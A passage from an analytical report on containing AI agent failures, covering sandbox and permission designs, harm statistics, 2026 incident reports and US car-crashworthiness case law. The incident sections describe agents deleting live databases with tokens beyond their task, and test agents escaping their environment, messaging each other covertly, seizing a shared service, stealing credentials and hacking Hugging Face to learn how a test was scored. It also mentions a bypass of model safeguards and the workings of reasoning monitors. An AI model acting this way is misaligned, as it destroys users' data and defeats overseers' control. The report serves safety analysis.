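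By default, Codex runs in a sandbox but does not export activity logs, which leaves a customer's security staff with little information. OpenAI (2026) turns on log export for its own employees, sets network rules they cannot override, and uses an AI system to sort through alerts before its security team reviews them. OpenAI described this arrangement in May 2026, before the changes it made after July.

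Google's agent for the Chrome browser is harder to secure because the user may be logged in to a bank, an email account and a shop at the same time. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that divides websites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Software that never sees the web pages decides which sites are relevant to the task. An agent shopping for a shirt therefore could not open the user's email, even if a product review contained an instruction to do so.

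Chrome also has a separate model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal, without seeing the web content that might have misled the agent. The agent must ask before it visits listed sensitive sites, such as banks, and it tries to pause before payments. Parker gives no success rates for these defences. The version Google launched was simpler than the published design and tracked only the sites where the agent could act.

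By contrast, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The browser opened Gmail without requesting approval, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for the same kind of access.

Google's other agent products make different trade-offs. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a hosted sandbox that, like claude.ai's, keeps the agent off the user's machine. Network access is off by default. Files persist between turns, which suits longer work but also means that a file the agent has corrupted can affect its later actions. In Google's programming tool Android Studio, granting one broad permission, such as writing files, also authorises all the related tools, according to Google's *Manage agent permissions*. This reduces the number of requests because each approval covers more.

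### The missing rate of harm

Anthropic's August report comes closest to measuring actual harm. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested.

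Auto mode could still cause more harm overall, depending on how many sessions of each kind the safety systems flagged. For example, if they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and five in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 120 of every million auto mode sessions. Users who choose auto mode may also give their agents different work.

Counts of blocked actions are just as hard to interpret. At Gusto, a payroll software company, auto mode blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that it works. But false alarms alone could explain that figure. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

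Comparisons between companies need similar care. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 planted attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automated reviewer. But even with permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models. The test therefore provides little information about q, the chance that a protection holds after the agent has gone wrong, because the Claude agents hardly ever went wrong.

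Company reports are more reliable as evidence that a particular kind of failure can happen. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing a test in which Claude stole credentials 24 times out of 25. Deployers can also use the reports to learn which settings to check. The companies have published the code for some of the software, including Claude Code's sandbox and OpenAI's reviewer, so outsiders can inspect it. But Michael and Roesner could not examine the internal rules of the five commercial agents they tried. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents, including an attempt to alter a live database, but it publishes only examples, not a count. A deployer that wants to apply the Hand test still has to estimate the probability of failure from its own records.

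### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

A company can also decide that none of its existing boundaries make a model safe enough for general release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a small number of partners. It later said it had judged the model's blast radius too high. The system card, a report published with the model, gives a more specific reason. In tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, and criminals could use that ability as easily as defenders. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks did not require the restriction.

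Anthropic uses "blast radius" more broadly here than in the rest of its account, to include harm to people other than the customer. A virtual machine on a customer's computer protects that customer from the agent. It gives other people much less protection if the customer wants to attack them, because the customer decides what the agent can reach. Anthropic therefore gave access to the model only to partners who would use it for defence.

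Anthropic was less restrictive with its own staff. It held its first 24-hour alignment review before letting them use an early version of the model widely, to reduce the risk of the model damaging internal systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. The review was a preventive measure and did not reduce what the model could access.

Anthropic expected to release models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's once defenders had strengthened important systems and safeguards had improved. On 9 June 2026 it launched one, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Axios noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners.

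The new safeguards made misuse less likely without removing the dangerous abilities, so anyone who got past them could still do great damage. The US government soon learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards, and on 12 June it issued an export control directive. Anthropic suspended access to both models. By the time it restored access to Fable 5, it had updated the safeguards and agreed to work more closely with the government on testing before release.

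## Incident reports: what decided how large the damage was

An agent can delete a database before anybody has time to react, so the loss from the deletions in 2026 depended mostly on which copies survived. Breaking into another company's systems may take an agent days, and the damage from the break-in that year depended on how long people took to notice it and stop it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

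On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a credential did not match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send the request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete the live database.

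Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

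Railway did recover the data that weekend. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case a data centre fails. The agent's request had gone through an old route that also made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The data had survived, but Crane could not see or reach it.

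Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that give access to only one workspace or project, but accepts that Railway did not make it obvious which one to choose. A narrower token would have reduced what the agent could access. But as Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens mainly limit where their holder can act, so one for the live project might still have allowed the agent to delete that project's database.

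ABC News spoke to both sides, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Most of the delay therefore came before the right person was working on the repair. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", which would put u, the share of the damage that somebody can undo, close to 1. But the severity formula leaves out the harm from being without the data in the meantime, which here fell on the rental companies. A deployer should find out how long its provider takes to restore a database and whom to contact at weekends.

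Railway also now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested by software, which used to take effect at once. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had those 48 hours to change their minds. Like the online shop's 24-hour wait on refunds, this delay works whatever caused the agent's mistake, but only if somebody notices in time and the agent's token can't shorten the wait.

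Crane gave a lot of space to the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence about the cause. A language model asked to explain a disaster will write something plausible, and in the tests by Mao and colleagues described earlier, agents often accepted blame for faults they had not caused. The confession does confirm Crane's statement that the agent's instructions contained a rule against destructive commands. The rule did not stop the deletion, and there was no safeguard outside the model to block it.

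### A hobby website and a television season

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the story from the developer's Reddit post. The title quotes the agent's message to the developer: "The database is destroyed. It is my fault."

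The agent had run a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties first, and the agent gave it the live one. Within about ten minutes, the reset had affected all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews. Two tables were lost entirely because the tool rebuilt the database from an outdated plan that did not include them.

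Backups restored only part of the data. The developer could recover most of the rest from copies that happened to exist elsewhere, but still had to rebuild the site and fill it again. The loss was small mainly because the website was a hobby. A business that gave an agent the same access could have lost far more from the same command.

Prisma, the company behind the database tool, has since argued for stronger limits in *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*. The tool now refuses its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person consents, but Prisma wants a system in which nobody can start the catastrophic action at all. Prisma is promoting a new version of its product, but the July case supports its argument. The agent had asked for a comparison, and the deletion was a side effect. A list of dangerous commands could easily miss such a command, whereas a database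 account with read-only access would have prevented the loss whichever command the agent ran.

The third deletion is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a report from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that an AI agent with access to a production server deleted the finished Swedish season of the TV show *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the whole season again.

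TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. There are no reports of what the agent was meant to be doing on the server. Who deleted the edit matters for deciding fault, but less for limiting damage, because in either case months of work depended on a backup that did not work.

| Incident | What the agent deleted | How long it took | What people got back |
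|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | The live database and access to its ordinary backups | 9 seconds | Apparently everything, after about two days |
| Personal website, July | The contents of the live database | About 10 minutes | Most of the data, after a rebuild |
| *The Challenge*, October (as reported) | The finished edit of a season | Not reported | The raw footage, but not the edit |

Nobody stopped any of these deletions in time, and at PocketOS nobody could have. People recovered data from copies the agent couldn't reach, which is consistent with the earlier section on undoing an agent's work. More surprisingly, many of those copies existed for some other purpose. Railway kept its disaster backups in case of fires and hardware faults, Crane rebuilt bookings from payment records, and the editors had footage because they had filmed it. A deployer could list such sources before it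 needs them, but they are a poor substitute for a working backup because somebody has to piece the data together by hand.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 with a detailed public record happened in July, while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. To see the models' full ability, the company ran them without some of the safeguards its customers get. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

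The agents were trying to do well on the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many of them had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted, so the attack did not raise their scores.

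OpenAI has also published a technical report, which gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they let it continue |
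| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the shared service, and staff discover that agents have taken control of it |
| 7 July | Tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents are on the internet and exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the runs |
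| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs, finds the link to Hugging Face and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. They copied four private code repositories and took credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system. They went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

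Hugging Face could undo some of this. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. The agents had proposed a change to one private repository, but it never became part of the company's software. Hugging Face couldn't be sure, however, that every copy of the stolen code and data was gone. Agents had put some of the private data into public datasets, so other copies might exist even if OpenAI deleted all of its own.

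### How the damage grew

OpenAI had designed the tests so that each agent worked alone, but many test runs shared a credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents used that credential to leave each other messages, so a discovery by one agent could help hundreds. On 10 July, for example, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others.

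These agents shared a place where all of them could read and write, but they had delegated nothing, so Muruaga's theorem about delegation does not apply. Parisel's method, which counts such links before deployment, is closer to what OpenAI needed. It would have flagged a service that thousands of supposedly separate agents could write to, but only if someone had listed the service as a link.

The shared messages also limited what better prevention could have achieved. After the incident, OpenAI tested the models with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. As a rough estimate, the same reduction would have cut the number of attackers from 700 to about seven. That would be a large improvement, but a single agent found the 14 credentials, and the message board let the others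 use them.

A service that many tests share is also hard to clean up. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new test runs, closed the route the agents had used to take control, and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages. But the new tests still depended on the service, and agents were misusing it again within about a day of the restart. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. The restart had brought back the conditions for the failure. Restoring an agent's memory can do the same if the memory contains the plan that misled the agent.

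OpenAI also missed several chances to stop the tests. The team that noticed the messages in late May did not pass this on to the people who handled the July outage. The staff who investigated on 27 June connected the activity to ExploitGym and the messages, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, the responders treated the takeover of the service as a security fault and fixed it, but their leaders did not know how much the agents were cooperating.

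Together, the warnings showed that the agents could cooperate, reach the internet and take over a service that everybody used. But each warning (some odd notes, a noisy test, a crashed server) may have looked manageable by itself. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response.

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Under the Hand test, the burden of acting on it was small, because pausing a benchmark delays some research by days. The incident delayed OpenAI's research much longer. By late August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI attributes the tighter safeguards partly to the abilities of its next model, so the incident does not explain the whole delay.

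Even on 19 July, staff didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own cloud storage, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI does not report that the agents tampered with the monitoring, but they came close to putting it in the same failure domain as the systems it covered, where one breach could compromise both.

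### Why it was not worse

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems. OpenAI noticed nothing until eight days after its agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face machine, and by then Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. T, the time before something outside the agent intervenes, therefore depended on Hugging Face's security team and not on OpenAI, which was running the agents.

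Hugging Face was unusually well prepared. It used language models to sort through security signals and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters, which are meant to prevent attacks, rejected material containing real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model running on its own machines. The filters had hindered its efforts to limit the attack, and a smaller victim might not have had an alternative ready.

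Some of the limits on access also held. One agent used a Hugging Face machine's temporary credential to try to list other machines and read stored secrets, and the system denied both requests. This blocked only that route and did not protect the company, because other agents found more powerful credentials elsewhere. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or how its products worked.

The agents' narrow goal probably also limited the damage. They were trying to learn about a test, and deleting Hugging Face's data or corrupting the models it hosts would not have helped them. An agent trying to cause harm could have done far more damage with the same access. A few agents refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Many of the runs also ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI had not designed any of these as safeguards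 and cannot rely on them to limit the damage in future incidents.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's redesign reduces what its test agents can reach and how long they can act. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines with no direct or indirect route to the live internet. Each sandbox and the cluster that contains it have separate network controls, so one failure should not open both. OpenAI has removed the old package service from this research environment. OpenAI now assumes that agents may take over any single machine or service, just as nuclear engineers assume that any single layer may fail when they insist on independent layers.

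The bigger change is meant to help staff respond faster. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running on these tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

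The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but under the new rule it would have stopped unless somebody could show that it was safe.

The incident gives some idea of what a one-hour response can prevent. Agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on 11 July, and 26 minutes later they had shared the stolen credentials with each other. A one-hour response starting at 04:38 would have ended too late to stop the sharing, but more than ten hours before the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems, at 16:07. In the PocketOS case, a one-hour response would have made no difference.

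OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, and hindsight had helped it improve the monitors it used for that study. A different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to spot.

An earlier alarm might not have changed the outcome. OpenAI carried on after an alarm two weeks before the break-in, so the duty to pause probably matters more than the extra day. But the rule still depends on people under pressure. If pauses are frequent and expensive, staff will be tempted to dismiss alerts as false, much as Claude Code's users came to approve almost every request. OpenAI is building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, but that would not help if somebody answers and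 misjudges the alert.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal starting date, but almost everything it read was from 7 July or later. Neither period includes the signs in May. METR did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes or confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, so the story of the missed warnings and the estimate of an extra day both depend on OpenAI's own account.

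The redesign does little to make the damage reversible, and perhaps it couldn't do more. OpenAI can delete its own copies of the four repositories, but Hugging Face still has to treat the code as exposed.

### How soon the victims find out

When nobody can undo the harm, telling the victim is often the most useful response. A company that knows about a break-in can change its passwords, search its records while it still has them and warn its own customers. In Haddon's scheme for road safety, notification would belong to the post-crash phase, along with emergency medical care.

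Hugging Face learned of the intrusion without OpenAI telling it, but other victims may have needed OpenAI to tell them. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during the incident its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents entered a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI was still notifying the owners of the services.

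From 9 to 13 July, agents used one outside account to store stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI identified the account only after the alert on 19 July, so it could not have warned anybody until almost a week after the agents had stopped using it. Slow detection therefore gives the agent longer to act and leaves the victim exposed for longer afterwards.

A developer can also discover a breach quickly but report it late. Suppose an agent copied a working password from the online shop in June, and the developer told the shop in September. The password could have stayed valid until then, and the shop might already have deleted the records showing who had used it.

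The damage might be minor, but the shop could not find out until it knew about the breach. The shop is equally exposed whether the developer was slow to discover the breach or slow to report it.

OpenAI's new response plan covers notification less firmly than stopping an agent. It will clarify who decides on notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but it describes no deadline comparable to the 30 minutes for pausing a test. A deadline for notices would be just as useful, and it could be counted from when the developer has good reason to suspect a breach. If it were counted from the end of a full investigation, a careful developer could take months and still be on time.

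### Failures that never become news

Larger collections of incidents exist. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker's involvement. Cyera sells software that protects company data and controls AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks big. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. METR's total includes faked results as well as break-outs from test environments, so some of its cases may not have caused damage that Cyera would count.

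Neither total shows how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. The totals are even less informative about containment, because people usually don't report an incident if the system blocks an agent's attempt to delete a database or the owner restores a backup in ten minutes.

News coverage makes containment and backups look less reliable than they are, because reporters are more likely to hear about incidents in which these protections failed. As an invented example, suppose agents delete 1,000 databases in a year, and the owners restore 950 of them from backups. If reporters hear about 2% of the restored databases (19) and 60% of the 50 lost ones (30), backups will have failed in 61% of the reported cases but only 5% of all cases.

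Public cases may also be biased in the other direction, with too many deletions and too few leaks. Deletions are hard to hide because customers notice when a service stops working. A company whose agent has leaked data may prefer not to disclose it, or may not even know, since the copied file is still where it was.

A deployer can still learn from a single case without knowing how common such incidents are. After reading about the PocketOS incident, the online shop could search every file its agent can read for tokens and check what each token permits. After reading about the Hugging Face incident, it could find out who has the authority to stop its agent at three in the morning.

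METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. That would help to explain why agents misbehave. Learning how well damage limitation works would also require records of incidents and alerts that caused little or no damage, such as a deletion that a permission blocked, a database restored in ten minutes, or a false alert. Without those records, nobody can use incident reports to estimate q, the chance that containment holds once an agent has gone wrong.

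## Case law: how car makers came to owe a duty to limit injury in a crash

Until the late 1960s, a US car maker could be liable for a defect that caused an accident, but usually not for a design that only made the injuries worse. By the late 1970s, most courts had accepted that makers also have a duty to limit injuries in a crash. Federal appeals courts, known as circuits, decided most of the leading cases. They applied state law, and where a state's courts had not settled a question, they had to predict how those courts would rule.

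### *Evans*: cars are not made for colliding

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left. The side collapsed onto him and killed him. The station wagon had an X-shaped frame without steel rails along its sides. His widow, Barbara Evans, sued General Motors (GM), arguing that the company should have foreseen such collisions and fitted side rails. GM had advertised such rails on a 1959 Oldsmobile as added protection.

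The trial court dismissed her claim, and two of the three Seventh Circuit judges agreed in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966). They held that a maker only has to make a car reasonably fit for its intended purpose, and that this purpose does not include colliding with things, even if the maker can foresee collisions. They pointed out that GM also knew people sometimes drove into water, but nobody suggested it had to equip its cars with pontoons. They accepted that requiring cars in which people could collide safely might be desirable, but they thought only a legislature could impose that requirement.

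Judge Kiley dissented because he thought a maker should give reasonable protection in accidents that buyers could not avoid even by driving carefully. Traffic accidents were killing more than 45,000 Americans a year. He wrote that Congress might well set standards later, but the court still had to decide whether Barbara Evans could try to prove her case.

### *Larsen*: collisions are part of driving

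In February 1964, Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair, and the impact drove the steering mechanism back into his head. The car's solid steering shaft began ahead of the front tyres and ended directly in front of the driver. The steering columns in Haddon's research, by contrast, were built to absorb this kind of impact. Larsen claimed the shaft had acted like a spear. GM replied that it had no duty to make a car safer for its occupants in a collision.

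In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit rejected that argument and allowed the claim to go ahead. The judges reasoned that cars are made for road travel, which always carries some risk of a crash. They cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills somebody. They held that a maker that knows this must use reasonable care to avoid exposing people to an unreasonable risk of injury in a collision.

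The judges also answered the other arguments from *Evans*. They agreed that GM did not have to build an accident-proof car "or even one that floats on water". By then Congress had passed a law on car safety standards, but it allowed makers that met the standards to be held liable under ordinary injury law. GM objected that juries would struggle to separate the injuries its design had caused from those the crash would have caused anyway. The judges replied that juries already made similar estimates in other cases, and that the difficulty was no reason to deny an injured person compensation.

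*Larsen* has the better argument. The pontoon example shows that the duty needs a limit, not that there should be no duty. Few cars end up in lakes, and fitting pontoons to every car would be expensive, whereas side collisions are common and some cars already had side rails. The Hand test can distinguish between these cases, and a footnote in *Larsen* quotes much the same test. The *Evans* rule excludes every collision, however likely it is and however cheap the protection.

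The rule also made little sense for safety equipment. A seat belt helps little except in an accident or an emergency stop, so a court that ignored accidents could hardly judge whether the belt was defective. The Third Circuit made this point in *Huddell v. Levin* (1976) and considered a maker's duty to build a reasonably crashworthy car beyond dispute.

Courts switched from *Evans* to *Larsen* at different times. Haase, in *Automobile Crashworthiness*, describes a federal judge who predicted in 1972 that Maryland would follow *Larsen*, but a Maryland appeals court then rejected it. In *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), the Seventh Circuit abandoned its own decision in *Evans*. Jessee Huff had died of burns after his truck hit an overpass support and its fuel tank caught fire. The judges accepted that *Evans* would have defeated his widow's claim, but they abandoned it because Indiana, whose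 law applied, had since adopted strict liability, which can make a seller liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. By then, most of the places that had followed *Evans* had also rejected it. When Colorado's highest court adopted the doctrine in *Camacho v. Honda Motor Co., Ltd*, it could cite a legal treatise that described the doctrine as almost universally accepted.

### What the injured person has to prove

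The modern rule is in section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. A Restatement summarises the law and suggests how to settle disputed points, but it binds nobody until a court adopts it. Iowa adopted section 16 in the Iowa Supreme Court's *Jahn v. Hyundai Motor Company* (2009), which concerned an airbag that allegedly failed to open after another driver went through a stop sign. The section has four parts:

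- (a) If a product was defective when sold, and the defect was a substantial factor in making the harm worse than it would otherwise have been, the seller is liable for the increase.
- (b) If the evidence shows how much harm would have happened without the defect, the seller pays only for the rest.
- (c) If the evidence cannot show this, the seller is liable for all of the harm.
- (d) The ordinary rules on shared liability determine whether the seller is also responsible for what other wrongdoers owe.

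In a typical design case, the injured plaintiff therefore has to prove that the design was defective, that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative, and that the actual design made the injuries worse. The alternative usually serves as proof of the defect. In *Huddell*, for example, an expert showed the jury other companies' head restraints. However, *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) explains that a plaintiff in Minnesota can make a case without proving a feasible alternative.

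Both sides usually argue in detail about the alternative design. The New Jersey Courts' *Crashworthiness* (2001), a set of model jury instructions, quotes a trial about a seat belt with a comfort feature that let it hang loose. The plaintiff proposed removing the feature, changing the belt's geometry or adding a device to tighten the belt in a crash. The maker replied that such a device could not take up 12 or 13 inches of slack and might cause people to slide under the lap belt. A plaintiff therefore has to show that a specific design would have worked better overall, not just that the existing one failed.

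Who caused the accident is irrelevant to whether the car was defective. The New Jersey instructions tell jurors to focus on how the occupants came to suffer worse injuries.

### Who must separate the two injuries

The enhanced injury is the part of an injury that a safer design would have avoided. Suppose a driver suffers $500,000 of harm in a crash, and a safer car would have reduced that to $100,000. The enhanced injury is $400,000, and the maker is liable for that amount if the evidence shows it clearly. Courts have disagreed about what should happen when the evidence proves that the design made the injury worse but not by how much.

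*Huddell* was a case of this kind. In March 1970, Benjamin Huddell, a psychiatrist, ran out of petrol on a bridge, and another driver hit his stationary car from behind at 50 miles an hour or more. His head struck the head restraint, which allegedly had a fairly sharp metal edge under two inches of foam. He died of brain damage the next day, though his other injuries were superficial. A jury awarded $2,024,700 against GM, the car's maker, and nothing against the other driver.

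The Third Circuit ordered a new trial. Experts had testified that Huddell would have survived with a better restraint, but not whether he would have escaped serious injury or been paralysed. The court held that GM was liable only for the enhanced injury, so his widow had to prove what injuries he would have suffered with the safer design. Judge Rosenn disagreed on this point and would have required her to show only that the defect had made a survivable crash fatal. GM and the other driver would then have had to divide the damages.

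Six years later, in *Mitchell v. Volkswagenwerk AG* (1982), the Eighth Circuit rejected the *Huddell* rule as a demand for "proof of the impossible". John Mitchell was a passenger in a Volkswagen that left the road and rolled over. A faulty door opened, and he was thrown out. The accident left him paraplegic and badly damaged his arm. Both sides agreed that he injured his arm outside the car, but they disputed whether he broke his back before or after leaving it. The jury assigned $360,000 of his $570,000 in damages to Volkswagen and $210,000 to the driver.

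The judges could not reconcile that division with the evidence. Volkswagen's share was too high if the rollover had broken Mitchell's back, and too low if the ejection had. They held that nobody could sensibly divide paraplegia into two parts, so Volkswagen and the driver were each liable for the whole injury if the door was a substantial factor in causing it. Under this rule, called joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the full amount from either of them, but only once.

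Section 16(c) follows *Mitchell*. New Jersey goes slightly further by formally requiring the maker to prove which injuries would have happened anyway. The *Huddell* court had tried to predict New Jersey law, and its prediction turned out to be wrong. The table applies both rules to the $500,000 example.

| What the evidence shows | Maker's liability under *Huddell* | Maker's liability under section 16 |
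|---|---|---|
| The design added $400,000 of harm | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| The design added harm, but nobody can tell how much | $0 | $500,000 |
| The design added no harm | $0 | $0 |

Under either rule, the plaintiff in the middle row could still sue the driver who caused the crash. But if that driver could pay only $50,000, she would collect just that under *Huddell*, compared with the full $500,000 under section 16 in a state that makes the car maker jointly liable for the whole amount.

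Neither rule is accurate when the evidence cannot show how much of the injury the defect caused. In this example, the maker pays $400,000 too little under *Huddell* and $100,000 too much under section 16. If the unavoidable injury had been $400,000 and the enhanced injury $100,000, section 16 would have made the larger error. The main argument for section 16 is that somebody has to bear the uncertainty, and it is fairer for the maker to bear it because the plaintiff has already proved that the maker sold a defective product that made her injuries worse.

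Section 16 probably also gives makers better incentives. Deaths and paralysis are among the hardest injuries to divide, so under *Huddell* a maker would most often escape liability for the worst harm its designs caused. Makers also know more than their customers about how their cars behave in crashes. If they have to pay for any harm they can't divide, they have a reason to collect the evidence needed to divide it.

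### No duty to build a tank

Courts that accept the duty still limit it. The Third Circuit held that makers need only take reasonable steps within the limits of cost, technology and what they can sell, and need not design for extraordinary accidents. It said that a seat belt that fails to protect somebody at 5 miles an hour is probably defective, but that a death at 100 miles an hour is much weaker evidence of a defect. In *Huddell*, the appeals court found that the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury to ignore the violence of the impact when deciding whether the head restraint was defective.

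What is reasonable also depends on the vehicle's purpose. *Wooten v. White Trucks*, a 1975 case, discusses an earlier decision about a passenger hurt when a Volkswagen microbus hit a telephone pole. The microbus had its front seat right behind the front wall, which left little to absorb an impact but made the vehicle cheap, manoeuvrable and roomy. The judges in *Wooten* saw that decision as a middle course between *Evans* and a world in which every approved car resembled a "$100,000 amphibious tank". According to *The Parameters of Enhanced Injury Law in Colorado*, a Colorado court held that makers do not have to build vehicles as strong as an army tank, but must avoid creating an unreasonable risk of making injuries worse.

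### When the injured driver was careless

Courts disagree about whether an injured driver's own carelessness should reduce her damages. The Iowa Supreme Court surveyed the cases in 2009 and found that most courts let the jury compare the driver's fault with the maker's and reduce the damages accordingly. If the driver in the example was speeding and the jury assigned her 30% of the fault, her $400,000 for the enhanced injury would fall to $280,000 in Iowa. In New Jersey, she would still receive the full $400,000 as long as the maker could have foreseen her speeding.

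Some courts compare the driver's fault with the maker's because they worry that careful drivers would otherwise pay for careless ones through higher car prices. Others refuse, reasoning that the duty exists to protect people from foreseeable mistakes, including their own. Limiting the maker's liability to the enhanced injury also already divides the damages, since the maker never pays for the $100,000 that the crash alone would have caused.

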